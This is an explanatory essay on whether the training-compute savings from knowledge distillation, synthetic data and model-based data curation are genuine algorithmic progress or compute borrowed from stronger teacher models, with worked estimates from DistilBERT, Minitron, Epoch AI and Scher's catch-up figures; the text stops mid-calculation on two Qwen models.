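# Distillation, synthetic data and curated data: efficiency gains or compute borrowed from stronger models?

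## How a stronger model can lower the cost of training a weaker one

In knowledge distillation, developers train one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs or judgements of another that has already been trained, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, which makes it cheaper to run. It also tends to need much less training computation to reach a given level of skill than a model of the same size trained only on ordinary text. Several newer practices use the same principle, including training on synthetic data (text that a model wrote or rewrote) and using a model to select the best parts of a web crawl.

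These practices are one reason small language models now match much larger ones from a few years ago. It is less clear whether they are better ways of training, because the usual figures for the student exclude the computation used to train the teacher.

### Measuring the cost

The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Passing one token through a model with $N$ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, takes about $2N$ FLOP, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. This is the forward pass, and a model that only reads or writes text needs nothing more. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. For a model that trains on $D$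 tokens the total is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about $6\times10^{20}$ FLOP, estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. This estimate leaves out some of the computation that relates distant tokens to each other, but it is accurate enough for most comparisons.

A better training method or dataset reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and the compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which it does so. If the old recipe needed $10^{23}$ FLOP to reach some test score and the new one needs $2\times10^{22}$, the gain is 5. In a February 2026 essay on software progress, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, draws this gain as the size of a leftward shift in the curve relating compute to capability. One of its examples is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that does substantially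 better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for the same training compute.

Gains like this can reflect catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. It is fairly easy to measure by choosing a score and tracking, from year to year, the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Frontier progress is improvement in the best capability reachable with a given amount of compute, where no stronger model yet exists. It is harder to measure because it depends on what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute, which nobody tested.

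Epoch AI considers a developer whose largest training run so far used $10^{25}$ FLOP. Distillation lets this developer match its best model's capabilities with less compute. But according to Epoch AI, it does not let the developer reach higher capabilities with the same $10^{25}$ FLOP, because the saving comes from data supplied by an existing larger model.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

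Logit distillation is the oldest of the methods in use and has the clearest mathematics. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to each possible answer before it converts them into probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Its starting point was that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot, and those ratios show how the network generalises.

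For a language model the procedure goes as follows. The developer feeds the same text to teacher and student. At each position both models output a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training then adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far off it was. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write a loss that mixes two aims. Leaving aside a small term that keeps training stable, it is

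$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\big[-\log q(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\Big[-\tau^2\sum_{a} p_\tau(a)\,\log q_\tau(a)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The token that comes next in the text is $x$, and $q(x)$ is the probability the student gave it, so the penalty is small when that probability is high. The second bracket compares the teacher's probability $p_\tau(a)$ with the student's $q_\tau(a)$ for every token $a$ in the vocabulary, and is lowest when the two distributions are the same. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two brackets, from 0, where the teacher has no effect, to 1, where the student is trained only to match the teacher.

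Both models' logits are divided by a temperature, $\tau$, before they become probabilities. A high temperature flattens the distribution and raises the tiny probabilities enough to affect training. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the weaker training signal from a flatter distribution. Busbridge and colleagues set both $\lambda$ and $\tau$ to 1 in their experiments after finding no significant benefit from other values.

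A full distribution carries more information than the correct token alone. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, give the example of the sentence "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", with the last word hidden. An ordinary training text supplies one word for that slot. The teacher, BERT, gives high probability to "day" and "life", and some to "future", "story", "world" and a long tail of others. A student trained on text alone would have to see many similar sentences to learn those proportions, whereas a teacher supplies its estimate of them, errors included, all at once. Hinton and colleagues add that such targets make the adjustments to the student vary less from one example to the next, so it can often learn from much less data.

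"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" shows how much a small network can learn from a large one's output probabilities. On a test set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the researchers trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities as well, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they raised a single number, the network's bias towards answering 3, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. They chose the new value using that same test set, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. Still, the smaller network can only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

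To use this method, the developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which in practice means owning the teacher or having a copy of its weights. The teacher also has to make a forward pass over every token the student trains on. By the rules above, that takes $2N_T$ FLOP per token, compared with $6N_S$ for training the student, where $N_T$ and $N_S$ are the two models' parameter counts. A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the compute required, not counting the teacher's own training. Past some point, a better teacher can also produce a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Large companies still use the method, and Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini models among those that gained from it.

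### Training on text the teacher wrote

Outsiders can see a commercial model's text but usually not its token probabilities. In output distillation, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards the answers that fail the available checks, and trains the student on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. Each token is a single draw from the teacher's distribution, so the student learns less from it than from the full list of probabilities. But the teacher can supply text that is rare on the web, especially long worked solutions to hard problems.

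Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to teach several smaller Qwen2.5 models that had already been fully pre-trained. About 4 billion tokens of R1's text were enough. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so generating that much text once takes roughly $3\times10^{20}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, more than ten thousand times as much. Almost all of the teacher's compute therefore went into training it, and someone who only downloads the text does not have to repeat that training.

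Generating synthetic data sometimes takes substantial compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4, though it calls this a relatively extreme case. Output distillation doesn't require consent from the stronger model's owner. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

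### Letting a model choose the text

A model can also help by selecting training text instead of writing it. Curated data is existing text that developers have filtered, deduplicated, scored or reweighted, and they often use a model for the scoring. The model grades each document, for instance on how much a student could learn from it, and the developer trains the student in the ordinary way on the documents above some cut-off. People wrote all of this text, and the scoring model contributes only a judgement about which of it is worth the student's limited training compute.

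Filtering can take more compute than training, because the scorer has to process all the text, including what the developer discards. Suppose a scorer with 1 billion parameters processes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps a tenth of them. Scoring takes $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP, and training a student of the same size on the remaining tokens takes $6\times10^{21}$, less than a third as much. A developer can reduce the scoring compute by having a large model grade a sample, then training a very small classifier to predict the grades for the rest. The filtered text can also be used to train any number of later models.

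Of all these methods, curation depends least on a stronger model. Removing duplicates needs no model at all, and a scorer can be weaker than the student it helps to train. However, the boundary between curation and synthetic data is blurred. Epoch AI's definition of curation includes having a model write out the reasoning steps for a basic mathematics problem, in which case the student is learning from text that a model wrote.

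### DistilBERT

An early example shows that the compute saved by using a stronger model depends heavily on what is counted. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, trained to fill in words hidden in Wikipedia articles and books. A year later, Sanh and colleagues at Hugging Face made a smaller version. They halved the number of layers, which reduced the model from 110 million parameters to 66 million, and started it from a copy of every second layer of the trained BERT. Then they trained it on BERT's own corpus with the mixed loss described above, predicting hidden words instead of next words, and added a term that brings the student's internal representations closer to the teacher's.

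On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tests, DistilBERT averaged 77.0 against BERT's 79.5, or 97% of the performance with 40% fewer parameters. The drop varied by test, and on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 69.3 to 59.9. Sanh and colleagues also removed parts of the training method one at a time. The average fell by about 3 points without the term for matching BERT's probabilities, and by 3.7 when the model started from random weights instead of BERT's layers. It fell by only 0.3 without the ordinary hidden-word loss, so training on the correct words added little once the model could learn from BERT's answers.

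Epoch AI's essay on compute-based policies puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3% of BERT's, and its essay on software progress restates this as a thirty- to forty-fold reduction. However, Sanh and colleagues, who trained DistilBERT, do not report BERT's compute. They trained DistilBERT on 8 GPUs for about 90 hours, or 720 GPU-hours, and compared this with RoBERTa, a more heavily trained successor to BERT that took 1,024 GPUs for a day, or 24,576 GPU-hours. That ratio is 2.9%, which may be the source of the 3% figure. If so, DistilBERT's share of BERT's own compute was higher, perhaps much higher.

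The 3% figure covers only the training of DistilBERT, the student. It leaves out BERT, the teacher, which supplied the probabilities DistilBERT was trained to match and the layers it copied. If the 3% is right, the two models together cost about 103% of what BERT cost alone, and a more accurate figure for the student would change only the 3%. If BERT had not existed, anyone building DistilBERT would have had to train the teacher first, spending more in total than BERT's developers did and ending up with a weaker model.

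But BERT already existed, and people were using it for other things. Amortisation means spreading the teacher's compute over all its students and other uses, so only part of the 100% would count towards DistilBERT. That share is hard to determine. Busbridge and colleagues fitted a scaling law and similarly found that distillation can beat ordinary training if the teacher already exists or has further uses, but loses if a developer trains a teacher for one student.

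### Why the cost of experiments matters

The accounting is also used in the debate about automated AI research. AI systems can quickly propose changes to a training method and write the code for them, but finding out whether a change works usually takes a training run. A run made to test an idea rather than to make a product is called an exploratory experiment. Many are proxy runs, which are small, use little compute and are meant to predict what happens at larger scale. Together, exploratory experiments use a great deal of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the run that produces the finished model follows a long and expensive series of experiments.

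Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and compute as inputs that limit each other: ideas are worth little without the means to test them, and compute is worth little without ideas. He borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

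Under this formula, if automation multiplied research labour by ten while compute stayed fixed, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If every experiment also needed only a tenth of the compute, the effect would be the same as having ten times the compute, and progress would be 10 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but they illustrate why reducing the compute needed for training could speed up research so much.

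Analysts disagree about how tightly compute limits research today. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 and that most of the acceleration is due to AI, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli replies that a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

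There are two questions about the savings from distillation, synthetic data and curation. The first is whether they come from better training methods or from compute that the teacher's developer has already spent. The second is whether they apply to exploratory experiments at all, especially those at the frontier, where researchers are trying to build a model better than any that could teach it.

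## The view that the gains are borrowed compute

On one view, small models trained with help from a stronger model only appear to save training compute, because the stronger model's developer spent most of it earlier. If this is right, the fall in compute needed to match an old model is weak evidence that training methods are improving. The savings should also disappear when no stronger model is available, because none exists or its owner refuses access.

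### What the usual figures leave out

Training compute is usually counted as the sum of two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance to follow instructions or to reason at length. According to Epoch AI's essay on compute-based policies, a collaboration with writers from Google DeepMind, pre-training made up 90–99% of the total when the EU drafted its AI Act and was a reasonable guide to a model's capabilities. The essay argues that the total has become a poorer guide because developers now spend compute on work that belongs to neither stage.

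Compute-based rules typically count only the student's own training for a distilled model. Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth, so such a count would leave Behemoth's compute out of their totals.

Regulations differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The EU AI Act counts it, while the Biden administration's now-defunct executive order on AI did not. This compute is also becoming harder to count because models now generate more than training text. Kimi K2's developers used models to generate whole practice environments for post-training, including the tasks, tool descriptions and grading rubrics.

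The rules that Epoch AI reviewed also leave out the compute behind reward models, which are separate models that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Building a reward model can mean generating millions of responses and then training on them. OpenAI researchers gave reward models and a "universal verifier" much of the credit for their system's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

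Researchers who study AI progress have the same problem as regulators. Epoch AI's widely used estimates of training compute also include pre-training and post-training but not the compute used to generate synthetic data. Anyone who plots capability against these estimates will mistake gains that came from a stronger model's outputs for gains in training efficiency.

Still, the compute missing from the total may not explain the gain. The same essay describes a large improvement that needed little extra compute of any kind. OpenAI's o1, in its high-effort setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although it is guessing that o1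 started from GPT-4o. If the guess is right, a new training method can make a model very capable for its training compute without uncounted help from a stronger model.

### Measuring progress without distilled models

A careful estimate of progress in training methods should therefore exclude distilled models, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) do in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first put models on a common scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to fit a capability $C_m$ for each model and a difficulty $D_b$ for each benchmark. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and rises as its capability exceeds that difficulty. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

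They then related capability to the compute of the final training run, $F_m$:

$$C_m = k\,\ln F_m + b.$$

The slope $k$ is the amount by which capability rises as compute grows. The intercept $b$ stands for the quality of the methods and data, so a model with a higher $b$ needs less compute to reach the same capability. To estimate $k$, Ho and colleagues used families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The three Llama families with enough data gave an average of 0.168. With $k$ fixed, they could work out $b$ for every other model, and among undistilled models at the frontier of capability it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of about

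$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right)\approx 6.$$

This estimate is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama family supplies the slope, the annual factor could be anything from 1 to 50.

Distilled models distort the calculation because the teacher's compute raises $C_m$ but does not appear in $F_m$. The equation then assigns the difference to $b$, where it looks like a better method. If a teacher's help were worth ten times the student's own compute, $b$ would rise by $0.168\times\ln 10\approx0.39$, which is more than a year of measured progress. Ho and colleagues say they dropped distilled models because of this hidden compute, and they cite Epoch AI's essay in support. One objection is that dropping these models also discards any real progress they contain.

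With the distilled models put back, the measured rate was about 5 times a year, slightly below the original 6 and well within the uncertainty. The rate should have risen if borrowed compute accounted for much of the apparent progress. With the slope from the first Llama family, the rate stayed at 5; with Llama 2, it fell from 4 to 3; and with Llama 3.1, it stayed at 20.

This is a problem for the view. A defender could reply that adding distilled models changes little because the calculation follows models that were among the most capable at their release, and distilled models are mostly cheaper versions of those. But Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest $b$ at each date, whatever their capability, and a small model taught well by a stronger one should stand out there. Those rates barely changed either, from 8, 4 and 30 to 9, 4 and 30 for the same three families.

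A better reply is that nobody outside the companies knows which models belong in which group. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that public information often doesn't show whether a model was distilled. They suggest that even OpenAI's o3, which advanced the frontier when it appeared, might have learned partly from GPT-4.5. They also think that many recent models trained on synthetic data, in amounts they could not determine. The supposedly undistilled group may therefore include many models that had teachers, and comparing the two groups would then tell us little. Also, if teachers had helped new models by about the same factor throughout the period, $b$ would be higher in every year but would rise no faster, so its yearly growth rate would not show their help.

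The result rules out a simple version of the view, that models publicly known to be distilled produce most of the measured trend. Other models may have been distilled without disclosure, and these data are not enough to determine how much this contributed to the trend.

### Why the largest savings are below the frontier

If the compute savings come from stronger teacher models, they should be largest at modest levels of capability, where a developer has many such models to learn from. Ho and colleagues looked directly for later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. The reductions they found ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 per year, and they consider the method unreliable. Results from a larger dataset are clearer.

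Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, and fitted

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is a model's score corrected for guessing, and $c$ is its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ is the gain shared by all developers by a given period, $\nu_j$ is the efficiency of a particular developer, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder for the individual model. Dividing any of these effects by $\beta_c$ converts it into equivalent compute. The shared effect between the first and last periods was 0.692, and $\beta_c$ was 0.789, so progress common to all developers was equivalent to multiplying training compute by $10^{0.692/0.789}\approx7.5$.

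At the frontier this mattered much less than scale. The best model at the start of the data was Llama 2 70B and the best at the end was GPT-4.5, which used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and other large proprietary models are outside estimates, but scale remained dominant when the researchers removed models with such estimates.

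The result is very different at lower scores. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of compute any model had used to reach 15% on the corrected scale, a level that models had already passed by January 2023. That minimum fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of close to 8,000 when small developers were included, although they don't show the models behind the second figure.

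Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the 50-fold fall, is a good test of the borrowed-compute view. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia made it from Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters. The researchers ran a small sample of text through the large model to find which internal components mattered least, removed those, and retrained what was left to match the original's token probabilities. They did this twice, reducing the model first to 8 billion parameters and then to 4 billion.

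Mertens and colleagues put Minitron's compute at $10^{21.4}$ FLOP. This matches the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for 4.2 billion parameters and the 94 billion tokens of retraining, so the figure excludes the parent model. Running the parent over those tokens to obtain its probabilities would take about $2.9\times10^{21}$ FLOP, more than Minitron's own retraining. Training the parent on 8 trillion tokens took about $7.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP, while Google's Flan UL2, the model at the start of the series, took about $1.3\times10^{23}$. With the parent included, Minitron's compute is about six times that of Flan UL2, the model it is supposed to have matched with a fiftieth of the compute.

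As with BERT, counting all of the parent model's training compute against one student would overstate the compute behind that student. Muralidharan and colleagues calculated the compute for a family of three models with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters. Each of the two smaller models needed about a fortieth of the tokens required to train it from scratch, but the largest still needed a full training run, so the compute for the whole family fell by a factor of only 1.8.

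One of their experiments also shows how much depended on the teacher. They trained several 4-billion-parameter models with the same amount of compute. A model that started from random weights scored 24.4% on MMLU, about the same as guessing on its four-option questions. One pruned from the 15-billion-parameter parent and retrained on ordinary text scored 24.6%. When the parent also acted as the teacher, supplying its probabilities during retraining, the score was 37.8%, even though running the parent used so much of the compute that the student trained on only two-thirds as many tokens. Nearly all of the gain on MMLU therefore came from the teacher's probabilities. Pruning alone did help on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, so the inherited weights had some value.

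Minitron is only one model, and the wider pattern has other possible causes. Mertens and colleagues say that teacher models could make one developer more efficient than another, but so could good datasets, fine-tuning strategies and engineering skill, and their regression cannot separate these. Teacher models may help explain why Nvidia and Microsoft have the highest measured efficiency, about 60 times that of small developers. Nvidia made Minitron, and Microsoft trained phi-4 on an unusually large share of synthetic data. DeepSeek's measured efficiency, however, is only 2.3 times that of small developers. The 7.5-fold shared gain may also come partly from teacher models, because the regression would count the benefit of synthetic data as shared progress if many developers began using it at about the same time.

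The same pattern could arise without any teacher. Mertens and colleagues suggest that developers can test and refine a small model many more times than a large one because each experiment costs less, and that a given proportional improvement is easier to find when the starting point is low.

Selection is another explanation, especially for the factor of 8,000. Taking the least compute used by any of several hundred models selects the most unusual one. Even among models from a single developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Small developers are the least efficient group on average, yet including them raises the saving from 50-fold to 8,000-fold. This suggests that the increase comes from a few extreme models, which may reflect narrow fine-tuning or faulty data. Such extremes are more likely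 because Mertens and colleagues usually assigned a fine-tuned model the token count of its base model. A small developer who fine-tuned a base model on a stronger model's answers would therefore gain capability in this dataset with no recorded increase in compute.

Borrowed compute would produce this overall pattern, but so would running many experiments that need little compute and selecting the best results. The Minitron case is firmer evidence, because the teacher is known and its compute is easy to estimate.

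### When the teacher belongs to someone else

Nvidia owned Minitron's teacher model, but many developers rely on a competitor's model, and the competitor can refuse access. How much a refusal matters depends on how much the developer saves by using that model.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Anson Ho, who also led the work on the common capability scale, examines whether developers with little compute can keep up with those that have far more. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho thinks a developer could get close to a stronger rival's broad capabilities with several times less compute by training on the rival's outputs, but he doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. The saving can be much larger for a narrow set of skills, as it was for the models trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1.

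He admits that the evidence is thin. He cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation could have contributed at most a factor of six. He also cites OpenAI's mini models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require recalling facts. These are comparisons of token and parameter counts, so neither measures training compute directly.

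In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that shows how uneven the benefit can be. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on reasoning traces (the written working that leads to an answer) from three commercial models. They compared the result with the untuned model and with one trained only on questions and answers.

| Training data for the student | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
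|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The traces greatly improved the student's results on the easier problems, but on the harder ones they added between 1 and 5 points over training on questions and answers alone. The comparison does not include solutions written by people, so it cannot show how much of the gain required a model as the teacher.

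The gain did not require a commercial model either. In their main experiments, Allouah and colleagues used an open teacher with 7 billion parameters, and the same student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, roughly the same as with the commercial traces. A developer who loses access to the newest models may therefore find an adequate substitute for some skills. However, this teacher had itself learned from R1, so some of the compute behind it also came from another developer.

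In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, in violation of the company's terms of service and regional restrictions. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China. An article in Just Security concluded that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, which is what the borrowed-compute view would predict.

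The accusations are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and a count of exchanges does not show how much the resulting models improved. The volume could still have been significant. Ho estimates that MiniMax's share alone might have been 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek's smaller models needed from R1.

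Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, replied to the accusations in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He accepts that some Chinese companies abused their access and wants the abuse stopped. But he thinks "distillation attack" is the wrong name for it, because distillation is standard practice across the industry. Anthropic also calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. According to Lambert, the Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open ones. Elon Musk told OpenAI's lawyer in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology.

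If Lambert is right, borrowing is much more common than the dispute suggests, which supports the view but also makes the amount of borrowed compute very hard to calculate. He gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to write training data for a small program that converts PDFs into clean text. The program then produces a large amount of text, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on that text. It is unclear whether the final model was distilled from GPT, and there is no obvious rule for how much of GPT's training compute should count toward it.

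Owners of strong models already restrict their use as teachers. Their terms of service generally forbid using the outputs to build competing language models, although Lambert says they have rarely enforced this. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also limit how much of a model's reasoning users can see, by hiding the full trace or replacing it with a summary. However, Allouah and colleagues found that student models still learned a fair amount from summaries.

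Some methods alter a teacher's outputs so that a student learns less from them. In tests, one such method, antidistillation sampling, reduced an ordinary student's score on GSM8K from about 57% to 34%, but a student that gave more weight to the most useful examples still reached 52%. The method also reduced the teacher's accuracy from 87% to 82% and nearly tripled the time it took to generate answers. A company that sells access to a model therefore has trouble protecting it from distillation without making the product worse.

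Withholding the model altogether would be more effective. Ho points out that the leading companies could keep their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers, leaving other developers to learn from weaker ones. Those developers' savings would then depend on their competitors' decisions, unlike savings from a better training method they had worked out themselves.

Ho and Lambert both think that even full access to a teacher's outputs is not enough to give a model broad reasoning ability, and that developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Lambert also passes on an argument from the writer Kevin Xu that American companies might do better to let Chinese developers keep distilling their models. Xu reasons that if Chinese developers rely on distillation to stay close to the frontier, they may never learn the techniques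 they would need to take the lead, and that cutting them off would force them to start learning those techniques.

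## The view that the gains are real progress

A developer planning a new model has no reason to count the compute another company has already spent on a teacher, because no later decision can change that amount. If the developer can use the teacher, it can match the teacher's performance with less compute than before, and the saving is real. Training a good student from a teacher also takes skill. Researchers had to invent the methods, and on this view those methods are progress in the same sense as a better network design.

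### What the next developer has to spend

The sunk-cost argument matters most for predicting who will be able to build a given model. Suppose the first model with some dangerous skill took $10^{25}$ FLOP and the requirement falls twentyfold in a year. Any group with $5\times10^{23}$ FLOP available can then build one too. Adding the first developer's compute to the newcomer's total would greatly understate the newcomer's ability to do so.

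The argument only works if the newcomer has access to the teacher. If anyone can download the teacher's weights, that access is permanent, because the owner cannot take the copies back.

The claim about methods needs its own evidence, because the next developer could save a great deal without anyone having invented a clever method. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, is an example of what the methods can involve. According to *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, DeepSeek started from an earlier model, V3.1-Terminus, and added a component trained on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which tokens in a text the earlier model would focus on. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the whole model on about 100 billion tokens so that it could work from only the most relevant tokens in a text. Finally, the team fine-tuned five specialist versions of the base model, for skills such as mathematics and coding,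 and distilled all five into one.

The new model performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus on many benchmarks and processed long inputs two to three times as fast. It learned from V3.1-Terminus which parts of an input to focus on, but that model was slower, so the extra speed must have come from the new design. But this saving is in running the model, and it doesn't show how much training compute such methods save.

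Developers with good teachers also get different results. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares small models that use 3 to 4 billion parameters per token. On the company's Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B A3B scored 37, Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B scored 31 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored about 24. Google and OpenAI had much stronger models to use as teachers than Alibaba's best model, so a strong teacher is not enough. But gpt-oss-20b is an older model, and the three may have trained on very different amounts of text, so the comparison is only weak evidence that Alibaba's methods were better.

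### Scher's estimate of catch-up progress

Aaron Scher gives the most detailed evidence for this view in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He set out to measure catch-up progress, counting savings from any source, including teacher models.

He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He fitted a straight line through these record-setters,

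$$\log_{10} C = a - s\,t,$$

where $C$ is training compute and $t$ is the release date in years. The slope $s$ is the number of factors of ten by which the requirement falls each year, so the annual reduction is $10^{s}$.

| Score reached | Record-setting models | Period | Annual reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
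| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6× |

The median of these rates is 16 times a year, so the compute requirement halves about every three months. Scher also took a weighted mean of the slopes, choosing the weights by judgement. He gave more weight to scores with many record-setters and none to scores of 50 and above. The result was $s=1.76$, or 57 times a year, which he rounds to 60.

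The weighted mean depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, without which it would be about 25 times a year. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. As Scher says, training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. The median is less sensitive to a line like this.

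Several lines also start with too much compute, because their first model is as large as GPT-4, and this makes the later savings look bigger than they were. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20, but weaker models had certainly passed the lowest of those scores before it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3, but Scher had no compute estimate for it. The lines for scores of 30 and above all cover less than nine months, so their annual rates assume that progress would have continued at the same pace.

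Scher's own estimate is lower than his weighted mean and much less precise. Taking other research into account, he expects a 20-fold reduction or so over the next year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 200. His earlier estimate of about 3 times a year came from a study of pre-training up to 2023.

### Two Qwen models

To check the trend, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B uses all 72 billion of its parameters for every token and trained on 18 trillion tokens. Scher added 10% for post-training, which gives

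$$1.1\times6\times(72\times10^{9})\times(18\times10^{12})\approx8.6\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

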